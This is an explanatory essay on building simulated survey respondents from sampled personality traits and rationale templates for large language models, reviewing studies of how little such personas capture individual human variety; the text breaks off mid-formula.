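# Simulated people built from sampled personality traits and rationale templates: what they miss of human variety, and how far memory and richer models help

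## What is a persona built from sampled traits and rationale templates?

A persona is a short description of a person. A researcher writes one, puts it before a question, and asks a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to answer as that person would. The answers stand in for those of human respondents. A program can also write the personas, so simulating ten thousand people takes little more work than simulating ten.

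Many of these descriptions are based on personality scores. The program draws the scores at random from a distribution, turns them into words, and often adds a stock explanation of why someone with those scores would choose as they do. A trait-sampled persona is one whose scores are drawn this way rather than measured from a real person. A rationale template is the fixed pattern that supplies the explanation, usually taken from a psychological theory.

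Simulated people are used in several fields. Social scientists can test a questionnaire on them before paying real participants, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*. Modellers populate artificial societies with them. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews platforms ranging from a sandbox town of 25 inhabitants to a city simulation with more than 10,000. AI developers use them in place of real users to train assistants. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), an assistant learns from simulated people's preferences to anticipate what its user wants.

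Developers also use personas to produce synthetic preference data, which are artificial ratings of AI answers that replace the human ratings normally used in training. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), each persona scores an answer from 0 to 10, and the mean score becomes the "ground truth" label. The motive is mostly practical, since developers turn to synthetic people when recruiting real ones is slow or costly (*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, 2026).

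### How to build one

The builder first chooses a trait scheme, most often the Big Five. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (Tian, Mohler and colleagues, 2026) describes openness as willingness to try new experiences, conscientiousness as organisation and self-discipline, extraversion as sociability and assertiveness, agreeableness as cooperativeness and compassion, and neuroticism as a tendency toward negative emotions. Psychologists identified these traits by collecting personality words from the English dictionary, having people rate themselves on the words, and using factor analysis to find which ratings rise and fall together. Huang and colleagues think the scheme is a natural fit for language models, since both grew out of ordinary language. Because the traits come from self-ratings, a Big Five score summarises how people describe their own habits and doesn't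 include what has happened to them.

Next come the scores. The crudest method is a coin flip per trait. Tian and colleagues, who study how news of protests and violence spreads through a network of 128 simulated users, set every trait to high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, and scatter these at random over the network. A finer method draws from a bell curve. Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, simulate 537 Americans and Canadians and draw each trait T from a normal distribution with the mean μ and variance σ² reported for the persona's country:

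Tᵢ ~ N(μᵢ,country , σ²ᵢ,country), with Tᵢ kept between 0 and 1 and i running over the five traits.

The formula has no term that ties one trait to another. Real traits are somewhat correlated, and builders differ in how much of this correlation they keep. When Huang and colleagues generate 200 people from published summary statistics, they preserve the correlations among the three sub-traits inside each trait but assume that the five traits are unrelated. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, go further by using a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that joins several distributions while preserving the correlations between them, to build 5,000 profiles from the answers of several hundred real adults. Some builders don't sample at all. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models decide in character, sets its characters' scores by hand and openly presents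 them as "predefined design coordinates", not measurements of real people.

Each trait score then has to be put into words. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a psychologist's list of 70 bipolar adjectives (such as "silent" against "talkative" for extraversion) and adds qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to describe up to nine levels per trait. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026) uses the same method with only three levels. An agent who is neutral on a trait gets both the low and the high adjectives, so the description of an average person seems to contradict itself. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) keeps the number in the prompt. A fixed sentence explains what high scorers are like, and the next gives the persona's own score out of the maximum. Huang and colleagues use the longest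 description, writing out all 60 items of a personality questionnaire as sentences ("I am fairly organized").

Builders also add demographic details to the traits. The prompts of Marigliano and colleagues include a name, age, gender, education, occupation, institution, country and political leaning. Some builders have a language model combine these details and traits into a description. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) instructs the model to write 100 to 150 words, beginning "I am...", that turn the traits into a believable person with motivations and challenges. The input contains only demographics and high/low ratings, so the model has to make up the motivations and challenges.

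The last ingredient is a rationale template, which supplies the reason for the persona's choices. In its simplest form it reads, "Because I am X, I tend to Y, so I choose Z." The profile card in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) partly follows this form. One slot holds guidance on emotional expression based on the neuroticism score, and another holds decision advice based on values and attitudes to risk. *HEART-Bench* gives each character a "self-value logic", which for a character low in agreeableness is cost-benefit reasoning.

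Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, let a language model fill in the pattern. Their procedure is

r = LM(j, Q, ψ),

where j is a judgement the person has made, Q is the persona, ψ is a set of instructions based on one psychological theory, and r is the reason that the model writes. One of their examples is an older man who is somewhat dissatisfied with his job. Under Big Five instructions, GPT-4 put this down to extraversion that the job leaves unsatisfied, stifled conscientiousness, and neuroticism that magnifies the job's bad sides. Under instructions to explain by life experience, it produced a career that began in manual labour, moved to social work and ran into too much paperwork. Both read well, and the team concedes that such reasons may not be the true ones. They do at least start from answers that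 a real person gave. A trait-sampled persona has no such answers, so its template can only run forwards, from the trait to the choice.

With the text complete, the researcher adds the question and the model picks an option or writes a reply.

### Two people, one persona

In an invented example, Joan and Petra are both 36-year-old payroll clerks in the same county office, with the same schooling and salary. On a five-point scale, both score 3.2 for openness, 4.1 for conscientiousness, 2.8 for extraversion, 3.6 for agreeableness and 3.9 for neuroticism. Each has been offered a better paid but less secure job in another city and must decide whether to take it.

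Joan's family has savings and would support her for a year if the new job didn't work out. Petra's parents lost their home when she was eleven.

The procedure doesn't record either fact. The two women have the same traits and demographics, so they get the same persona, word for word, and the same rationale: "Because I am conscientious and prone to worry, I tend to avoid risks I cannot plan for, so I stay." Models usually answer with some randomness, so two runs might well return one "stay" and one "go", but that difference would come from the random number generator, not from anything that distinguishes the two women.

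It isn't obvious what the real Joan and Petra would do, either. Petra might keep the secure job because she knows what losing everything looks like, or she might take the higher salary because money in the bank is the only safety she trusts. Joan can afford either to take the gamble or to turn down the money. Adjusting a "risk" score up for one woman and down for the other therefore wouldn't fix the persona, because it would still lack what happened to each woman and what she made of it.

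*Is He Extroverted?* (2026) asks annotators to identify such gaps. They read a question, its context and a basic persona, then list up to five missing facts about the person that would be most likely to influence the answer. For the job offer, I would expect the list to include facts such as family savings and a lost home, though it could also include a trait score. Persona builders are aware of the problem. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, warns that its own profiles cannot capture the full complexity of lived experience or socialisation.

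### Demographic personas, life stories and digital twins

Trait sampling is one of several ways to fill in a persona, and builders often mix them. The simplest alternative is the demographic persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, draw age, sex, race and state jointly from US Census Bureau data, without using a language model. Drawing attributes separately can produce absurd people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance. Joan and Petra would still get the same persona, because their demographics are the same.

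A generated life story adds details that a model makes up. Li and colleagues have the model do this in stages. It first fills in items such as income and occupation, then politics and leisure, and finally writes a free narrative. One of their sample personas is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan with Big Five scores to one decimal place, an income of $185,000 and a habit of tapping his feet when he concentrates. This method could give Joan and Petra different biographies. It might even invent a repossessed house, but it would be as likely to give the house to Joan as to Petra.

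A digital twin simulates one identified real person from that person's own answers or records. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, describe two large collections of such material. In one, about 1,000 people gave self-reports that included two-hour interviews. In the other, Twin-2K-500, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions over four waves on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Twins could reflect the difference between Joan and Petra if somebody had asked about savings or childhood, or if some other answer revealed it. How much this material improves twins is a separate question, and not every study compares methods directly. *The Personality Trap* (2026), which generates populations from personality test scores, lists as a limitation that it did not compare them with populations built from demographics, individual data, biographies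 or interviews.

### Averages, spread and individuals

"The simulation matches real people" can mean three different things, and Ahn and colleagues give the cleanest way to separate them. Take one question, which survey researchers call an item. The item mean is the average human answer to it. A person's deviation is the difference between that person's answer and the item mean, so that

answer = item mean + deviation.

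A simulation matches the item mean if its average answer equals the human average. It matches the spread if its answers also vary around their mean as much as the human answers do, with the same distribution shape. Individual fidelity also requires the simulation of each person to predict how that person's answer differs from the human average.

Suppose Joan, Petra and two colleagues, Ida and Tom, rate from 0 to 100 how willing they are to take the job, and three simulations predict their ratings. The numbers are invented.

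| | Joan | Petra | Ida | Tom | Mean | Standard deviation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 22 | – |
| Flat simulation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Shuffled simulation | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 22 | 40 |
| Shifted simulation | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 22 | 10 |

The flat simulation gets the item mean exactly right but has no variety. The shuffled one has the right mean and spread because it consists of the four real answers, but each is assigned to the wrong person. Ahn and colleagues make the general argument that shuffling predictions among people leaves the mean and spread unchanged but destroys individual fidelity. The shifted simulation, by contrast, predicts everyone's deviation perfectly but overstates the group's willingness by ten points.

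I think readers are most easily misled by the last column. Average error is a common way to score simulations of particular people, yet the flat simulation, which uses no information about any individual, has half the average error of the shuffled one. Correlations across many questions have a similar flaw. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, so a simulation that uses only the average answer to each question will still correlate well with any given person's answers.

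Much of the literature has not tested for this. Among 52 empirical papers that apply such predictions, Ahn and colleagues found that 35 checked only item means, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers over multiple questions. All six measured average error or agreement, and none reported how the flat prediction would have done. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows the problem in a framing experiment, in which different wordings of a choice shift people's answers. The twins reproduced the overall effect well but gave essentially no information about which respondents departed from the average.

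Individual fidelity has no meaning for a trait-sampled persona unless the persona uses a real person's measured scores, because otherwise there is no one whose deviation it could predict. In one of their studies, Huang and colleagues built 438 agents this way, each from one participant's questionnaire. Even with measured scores, Joan and Petra would share a single persona, and no single prediction is closer to both 80 and 20 than 50, which misses each by 30.

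## How much of people's variety can sampled traits carry?

Joan and Petra are invented, so they show only that two people with the same trait scores might act differently. Psychologists have measured how differently such people do act, for hundreds of pairings of a trait with a behaviour or life outcome. Their measurements set an upper limit on how much of people's variety a persona built from sampled traits could convey, even if every later step worked perfectly. These steps are imperfect because the program that draws the scores can lose the correlations between them, and the language model then has to act on the resulting scores.

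### What trait scores predict about real people

The usual measure of how two things vary together is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when they don't rise and fall together. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of people's differences on one measure goes along with their differences on the other. When r = 0.3, that share is 9%, and everything else about people accounts for the other 91%.

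Most links between traits and outcomes are weaker than that. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, the psychologist Christopher Soto retested 78 published links, typically with about 1,500 people each. He found that 87% were statistically significant in the expected direction, but the links were typically only 77% as strong as first reported. At that rate, a published correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.23, and the variance it explains would fall from 9% to about 5%. In *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* (2020), Soto paired each of the five traits with 83 outcomes, from drug use to volunteering, in a sample of 6,126 Americans. Of the 415 pairs, 293 reached a correlation of 0.10 in men, women or both, a low threshold equal to 1% of the variance. Many of the links also shrank when Soto held the other four traits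 constant, since the traits overlap.

The Big Five traits are poor predictors of education and income, two outcomes that matter when simulating a society. *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, part of a debate over whether IQ or personality predicts more, reports that all five traits together correlate at 0.23 with education and 0.20 with income. Single traits correlated below 0.10 with both, except for openness with education. A meta-analysis, *Work addiction and personality*, found an average correlation of only 0.10, even though work addiction might be expected to depend on personality. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) cite human research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Asking people whether they intend to do the specific thing predicts behaviour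 much better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

*The Mediation Effect of Coping Style* reports a stronger result: the Big Five explained 35% of the variance in life satisfaction among 2,357 Chinese adolescents, beyond what age and gender explained. But the adolescents rated both their traits and their satisfaction, so a habit of giving cheerful answers would raise the correlation. Soto's replications raise a similar concern, because the effects tended to be larger where the original study had measured the outcome by self-report, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*.

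| Predictor and outcome | Correlation | Variance explained | Spread left among people with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, work addiction | 0.10 | 1% | 99% |
| Five traits, income | 0.20 | 4% | 98% |
| Five traits, education | 0.23 | 5% | 97% |
| Stated intention, the intended act | 0.47 | 22% | 88% |
| Five traits, self-rated life satisfaction | 0.59 | 35% | 81% |

The last column, √(1 − r²), is the standard deviation among people with identical scores divided by the standard deviation in the whole population. Incomes among people with Joan's five scores would vary 98% as much as incomes in the whole population.

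Suppose a simulation lets traits influence each persona exactly as much as they influence real people, and adds nothing else. By the same arithmetic, its answers would have a standard deviation only r times the human one, or 30% of it when r = 0.3. A simulation that looks as varied as a real population must therefore get most of its variety from somewhere else. If the personas contain only traits, the likely sources are random noise and exaggerated trait effects.

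Traits are still a reasonable choice for a builder who wants a short, measurable description of a person. With r = 0.2, and assuming bell-shaped scores, about 56% of people in the upper half on the trait are also in the upper half on the outcome. That is nearly useless for predicting one person's outcome but quite useful for comparing two large groups. *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction* (Beck and Jackson, 2021) pooled data on 171,395 people from ten long-running studies and found that personality characteristics robustly predicted later outcomes, with few exceptions for particular kinds of people. Trait scores are also fairly stable. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, students' scores at the start and end of a term correlated at 0.54 or higher for every trait.

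Narrower traits, which psychologists call facets, can improve on the broad ones. Extraversion covers both sociability and assertiveness, so a quiet person who runs meetings firmly can get the same score as a chatty person who never pushes. Facet scores would tell the two apart. Sampo Paunonen and Michael Ashton compared broad and narrow scales on 40 kinds of behaviour in 2001, and concluded that adding facets together can lose information that predicts what people do. The jump from 0.20 for traits to 0.47 for intentions fits this, since questions that match an act more closely tend to predict it better. But to choose the right facets, a builder has to know in advance which act matters. Facets also describe only habits, so no facet of neuroticism would show that Petra's parents lost their home.

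### McAdams's three levels

The psychologist Dan McAdams described this gap in a 1995 essay, *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?* He divided knowledge of a person into three levels. The first is traits, which are broad tendencies used to compare people, largely regardless of circumstances. The second is what he called personal concerns, and later characteristic adaptations, such as goals, values, ways of coping and the demands of a particular role or stage of life. The third is the life story, the account people build of their past and expected future to give their lives some unity and purpose.

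McAdams thought traits were what you would want to know first about somebody you had just met, and he called trait research a "psychology of the stranger". But he objected to stopping there. He thought the other two levels don't follow from traits, so even a more detailed description of someone's traits wouldn't tell you their goals or life story.

Petra shows why. Her neuroticism score of 3.9 means she worries more than most people. A second-level fact might be that she won't feel safe until she has six months' rent in the bank. The third level is how she interprets losing her home. She might tell it as the story of a father who gambled on a new business, which would give her a reason to keep the secure job, or of a father who stayed too long in a dying trade, which would give her a reason to leave it.

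A model can invent a biography from trait scores and demographics. The biography has the form of this third level, but it can match Petra's real story only by luck.

### What independent draws break

Traits convey even this modest amount only if the program draws them in realistic combinations. In the student sample, agreeableness and neuroticism correlated at −0.40, so agreeable people tended to be calmer. A program that draws each trait independently sets that correlation to zero.

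Suppose 1,000 people have bell-shaped scores on neuroticism and agreeableness (each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and anyone who scores above 0 on a trait counts as "high" on it. Suppose also that a person's quarrelsomeness equals their neuroticism minus their agreeableness.

| | Traits linked at −0.40 | Traits drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| High on both | 185 | 250 |
| Agreeable and calm | 315 | 250 |
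| Disagreeable and anxious | 315 | 250 |
| Low on both | 185 | 250 |
| Standard deviation of quarrelsomeness | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| People scoring above 3 on quarrelsomeness | 37 | 17 |

Drawing each trait separately still gives it the right mean and spread, so checking one trait at a time would reveal no errors. But the traits are combined wrongly, which produces too many anxious but agreeable people and fewer than half as many very quarrelsome people as there should be. The 20 missing quarrelsome people could matter a great deal in a simulation of online arguments.

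Reducing each trait to high or low loses more. Someone just above the middle on anxiety gets the same description as the most anxious person in a thousand. For a bell-shaped trait, the two-way split correlates about 0.80 with the original score, so a trait that explained 9% of the variance in some behaviour explains less than 6% after the split. Tian and colleagues make both simplifications in their simulated network, where each of the 32 high/low profiles appears exactly four times among the 128 agents, whether it is common or rare among real people.

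The simulation loses the links between traits and age, income and education in the same way. Soto notes that agreeableness is somewhat higher among women and older adults, and that openness goes with more schooling. In an invented example, half of a population has a degree, and 60% of graduates are high in openness, against 40% of the rest. Whatever their schooling, 70% of open people and 40% of others support a proposal. Among real people, 58% of graduates and 52% of non-graduates would then support it. If the program ignores schooling when it draws openness, support is 55% in both simulated groups.

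The overall average is 55% in both versions. A researcher who checked only the average would accept the simulation, although it has erased the difference between graduates and everyone else. If the program also draws income and age separately, it erases the differences between income groups and between age groups too.

### MetaPersona: choosing attributes and keeping their links

One remedy is to look up which attributes matter for a given question and how they relate to each other. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a database for this from 11,638 empirical studies of people in psychology, economics, political science and neighbouring fields. They used the language model GPT-5.2 to extract the variables, the links between them and the direction of each link from each study's title and abstract.

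Given a question such as "who believes false headlines?", the system first finds the 100 most relevant papers and has a language model narrow them to 20. It merges their findings into a graph that runs from demographics (D) through psychological attributes (Z) to the outcome (Y). Then it ranks each candidate attribute z by

c(z) = number of findings linking demographics to z + number of findings linking z to the outcome,

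and keeps the top few, three in the experiments. For false headlines, one of them was cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. That isn't a Big Five trait at all.

Sampling follows the formula

p(persona) = P(D) · P(Z | D).

The demographics come from whole records of real people, so a persona's age, income and schooling belong together because they did in somebody's survey form. For the attributes, the system uses a Gaussian copula, the same device with which Weatherhead and colleagues preserved correlations between traits. It draws a set of linked bell-curve values u with a correlation matrix Σ and converts each one to the right distribution for its attribute:

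u ~ N(0, Σ), zⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(Φ(uⱼ)).

Φ turns a bell-curve value into a percentile, and Fⱼ⁻¹ finds the score at that percentile on attribute j. The procedure then adjusts the scores to each persona's demographics. Σ is the weak point because, although researchers observed that the links exist, most abstracts give only their direction, so the system often relies on a language model's estimate of their strength. The term "observed dependencies" is therefore only partly accurate.

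Ye and colleagues tested the personas on three surveys, using GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They compared these personas with others built from demographics alone, from demographics plus an invented life story, and from demographics plus attributes the model selected.

The gains were clearest for false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 overestimated people's ability to tell real headlines from fake ones by 0.25 with demographics alone and by 0.12 with MetaPersona. With DeepSeek, the bias fell from 0.20 under the best alternative to below 0.05 with MetaPersona. The simulated link between cognitive reflection and success at the task was 0.29, close to the 0.31 in the human data. On software developers' views of AI tools, GPT-5.2's agreement with matched respondents rose from 0.07 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

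MetaPersona helped little on the question of whether governments should reduce income differences. With GPT-5.2, it wasn't the best method on any measure. Education hardly predicts people's answers to this question (r = 0.04), but every kind of persona exaggerated the link. The plain demographic personas did so least, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.12 for MetaPersona.

The rise in agreement for developers must come from better use of the demographics or from a more realistic spread of answers. The program draws attributes at random given a respondent's demographics, so they add no information about that respondent beyond the demographics. Ye and colleagues, however, take the rise as a sign that the chosen attributes recover meaningful differences between people. The comparisons also don't isolate the value of joint sampling, because MetaPersona differs from the methods it is compared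 with in which attributes it uses as well as in how it draws them.

### Does the model act on its traits?

A language model given a "highly agreeable" persona is very good at describing itself as agreeable, but it also has to act that way. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do, using twelve instruction-tuned models. Six were small models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and six were large: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

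In their main persona experiment, the researchers used three styles of prompt to tell the models to be agreeable or high in self-regulation. The models then filled in personality questionnaires and did a behavioural task. The agreeableness task tested sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. The self-regulation task was a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, risking a penalty for more reward.

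Han and colleagues then asked whether they could tell from the results that the prompt had included a persona. They could tell easily from the questionnaires, where the regression coefficients were 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and 2.2 to 2.9 for self-regulation, but it was almost impossible to tell from behaviour. The coefficients for sycophancy ran from −0.05 to 0.32 and were significant only under some wordings. Those for risk-taking ran from −0.14 to 0.20 and were never significant.

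Even the self-descriptions had side effects. The self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness more than it raised self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness. So even if a builder samples trait scores with the correlations found in humans, the model may introduce different correlations when it acts them out. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), which measures models' behaviour directly instead of using the Big Five, cites research in which human personality scales often failed to keep their structure when models answered them.

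In another experiment without special personas, Han and colleagues tested whether models' self-reported traits correlated with their behaviour in the way human research predicts. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, at 82%.

Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in humans too, so this is arguably too strict a standard. To address that objection, Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, tested eleven models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They compared Big Five questionnaires with questions about the exact behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn cards carefully. When questions and task came in one conversation, answers to the specific questions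 correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average over three tasks, close to the human figure. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at 0.07 at best. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

This second result is limited evidence about trait-sampled personas. The researchers varied the random seed, the sampling temperature and the wording of a general instruction in these runs, but not the assigned traits, so there may have been little personality variation to detect. Their test with personas used 30 written character descriptions instead of trait scores. Adding these to the prompt made self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next. But where putting the questionnaire and task in separate conversations had removed the link between self-reports and behaviour, personas didn't restore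 it in any of the eleven models. Two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had kept the link without a persona, and personas weakened it in both.

Traits do shift what models write. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, generated 1,080 English conversations with GPT-5.2, and as many in Japanese. They varied the assigned trait, the role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and the style (emotional, rational or unspecified). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the personality that came across. In English, the three factors separately accounted for these shares of the variation in the ratings:

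| Rated trait | Trait in the prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

A builder can make GPT-5.2 sound neurotic very reliably. To make it sound conscientious, telling it to be rational works better than telling it to be conscientious. But these are ratings of talk by a model, and they don't show whether the speaker would keep a promise or turn over one more card.

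Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed models' personality traits without prompts. They found neurons whose activity differs between text typical of high and low scorers on a trait, then raised or suppressed that activity while the model worked. They tested small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on six standard benchmarks, including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Psychological research suggests, for example, that openness should help performance and neuroticism should hurt it. The effects matched the direction expected in humans in 14 of 19 comparisons (74%).

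That is only a little better than chance. Nineteen coin flips give 14 or more heads about 3% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same models and tests. The count is also hard to reconstruct, because Chen and colleagues credit openness with 7 of 8 benchmarks, although they used six. In the four models of similar size, all ten trait settings improved instruction-following on average, and all ten harmed performance on one reasoning benchmark. When high and low extraversion both move a score in the same direction, part of the effect must come from changing the neurons rather than from the trait. Benchmark tasks also differ from the choices that simulated people are supposed to make.

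In other set-ups, traits influence the model's choices far more strongly than they influence people's. When GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to pass on news, the 32 profiles of Tian and colleagues fell into just two groups, one sharing it 5% of the time and the other 82%. The split was mostly due to openness. In a simple statistical model of the decisions, switching openness from low to high multiplied the odds of sharing by about 2,000. If the two groups were equal in size, membership alone would account for nearly 60% of the variance in sharing. In people, a trait normally accounts for 4% or less of the variance in a specific act.

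The likely reason is the prompt, which describes how high and low scorers behave and then asks the agent to decide based on its personality. A real person reading a news story gets no such instruction. When Han and colleagues gave their models a trait and then a task that didn't mention it, the trait had almost no effect. In both cases the strength of the trait's effect seems to depend on how the researcher phrases the request, and neither result is close to the modest correlation found in people. The spread of the randomly sampled scores is therefore a poor guide to how varied the agents' behaviour will be.

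### How much could any short description explain?

When a persona predicts badly, the cause may be the model or the description. Hu and Collier (2024) separated these causes in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*. They took ten datasets that recorded people's judgements of whether texts were toxic, polite, ironic and so on, along with facts about the people judging. Before using a language model, they used ordinary regression to measure how much of the variation in judgements those facts could explain.

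Facts about a person explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in people's answers. These facts were mostly demographics such as age and gender, sometimes with attitudes or habits added. Hu and Collier ran a similar analysis on votes in the 2012 US presidential election, where demographics, attitudes and behaviour explained 72%. The value of a persona evidently depends on the question. A few facts about a person help a lot in predicting a vote in a polarised country, but they barely help in predicting whether that person finds a particular tweet offensive.

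The descriptions did little to improve the predictions of the models of the time. Adding persona details slightly worsened GPT-4's fit to individual judgements on three of the four datasets tested and slightly improved it on the fourth. In another test with 600 survey respondents, Tulu 2 with 70 billion parameters, one of the best models, captured 81% of the variation that regression could explain. But the models often explained none of the variation where regression explained less than 10% of it.

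Those models are long out of date, but the regressions on human answers are not, because they contain no language model. The regressions aren't a strict ceiling, since Hu and Collier assumed that each fact has a separate effect. A model that accounted for how, say, age and religion combine could do better. Their data also lacked personality scores. Depending on the dataset, the text and the recorded facts together left 25% to 70% of the variation unexplained, and Hu and Collier list personality among the possible causes, along with moral and political beliefs and lived experience. If traits predict these judgements no better than they usually predict specific acts, adding them would explain a few more percentage points of the variation.

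## Do templated rationales capture the reasons people have?

Traits and demographics alone don't explain a choice, so many builders of simulated people have the model add a reason. Joshi and colleagues tested in detail whether such reasons help, using a method called PB&J (Psychology of Behavior and Judgments).

### How PB&J works

The researchers take a respondent's demographics D and eight opinions that the respondent has already given, and rewrite each opinion as a first-person statement. A language model reads all of this and writes a separate reason for each statement, as if the respondent were explaining it. The finished persona pairs every judgement j with its reason r:

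persona = (D; (j₁, r₁), …, (j₈, r₈)).

A model then answers new questions as this person, and the researchers count how often it picks the person's real answer.

The researchers tried five kinds of reason. Free-form reasons explain the judgement without a template, while the other four follow templates based on psychological theories. The templates use life experiences, the Big Five personality traits, Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values (such as achievement, security and tradition), and primal world beliefs. Primal world beliefs are broad beliefs about whether the world is safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (a place where things happen for a purpose).

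One respondent, a liberal woman under 30 with a postgraduate education, was somewhat concerned that climate change would harm her personally. Using the Big Five template, GPT-4 explained that she is conscientious and plans ahead, that her openness lets her accept the scientific evidence, and that slight neuroticism makes her worry. Using the world-beliefs template, it explained that she sees climate change as an imminent threat because she doesn't believe the world is safe, and that she wants to learn more about it because she finds the world enticing. For the life-experience template, whose instructions call for specific details, GPT-4 gave her a degree in environmental science and a love of hiking and camping.

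Her record contained only demographics and opinions. Nobody had measured her traits or world beliefs, or asked what she studied. GPT-4 supplied the trait and belief levels, and the events, that would make her answer sensible.

### What the reasons added

The main tests used ten new questions for each of 750 respondents to American opinion surveys and ten new films for each of 100 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. For films, the eight known judgements were earlier ratings from one to five. In a separate pilot, 100 people wrote their own reasons for nine answers, and GPT-4 predicted their answers to 21 other questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that the model predicted exactly.

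| What the persona contains | Opinions, GPT-4 | Opinions, Mistral 7B | Films, GPT-4 | Pilot, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 45.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 24.3 |
| Demographics and judgements | 49.6 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 39.4 |
| … with free-form reasons | 53.7 | 47.0 | 24.8 | 44.6 |
| … with life experiences | 54.1 | 47.6 | 30.5 | 43.8 |
| … with Big Five reasons | 53.6 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 44.6 |
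| … with Schwartz values | 53.5 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| … with world beliefs | 54.4 | 45.5 | 38.0 | 46.7 |
| … with the person's own reasons | – | – | – | 48.5 |

The theories helped very little with opinions. GPT-4 gained 4.8 points with the best template, but 4.1 of those came from having any reason at all. The remaining 0.7 points amount to about 54 of 7,500 answers. The Big Five template did slightly worse than free-form reasons, and with Mistral, free-form reasons beat three of the four templates.

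Even the 4.8 points depend on how the researchers phrased the prompt. They used the wording that worked best for each method, addressing the model as the person ("you are...") for PB&J and describing the person in the third person for the baseline. When PB&J also used the third person, its lead shrank to between 0.8 and 1.5 points. When both used the first person, the lead was 22 points, because the baseline fell to 32%. Comparing each method at its best is defensible, but a range of about 1 to 22 points shows that GPT-4 is very sensitive to wording. None of the baselines simply gives the most common answer to each question, so some of the gain may come from predicting the average opinion better.

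The template clearly mattered only for films. Free-form reasons made GPT-4's predictions much worse, while Schwartz values raised its score about five points above the best baseline. But that baseline was weak: about 35% of all ratings are fours in the older MovieLens datasets, which record users' ages and occupations, so a program that always answered "four" would do about as well as the baseline. The templates also changed how high the predicted ratings were overall. Joshi and colleagues found that to match the real distribution, the predicted ratings would have to move by 1.33 stars with free-form reasons, 0.75 with demographics only and 0.61 with Schwartz values. Part of the template's benefit may therefore have come from a more realistic mix of high and low ratings, rather than a better idea of which films a particular person likes.

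In the pilot, people's own reasons did best, although their lead over the world-beliefs template wasn't statistically significant. They were also the shortest, averaging 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 124 for the template. Combining all the templates gave a worse result, 41.4%.

### Why a false reason can improve a prediction

A generated reason can't contain new information about the person. The model writes it from the demographics and judgements J that are already in the persona, so in the notation of information theory

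I(Y; D, J, r) = I(Y; D, J),

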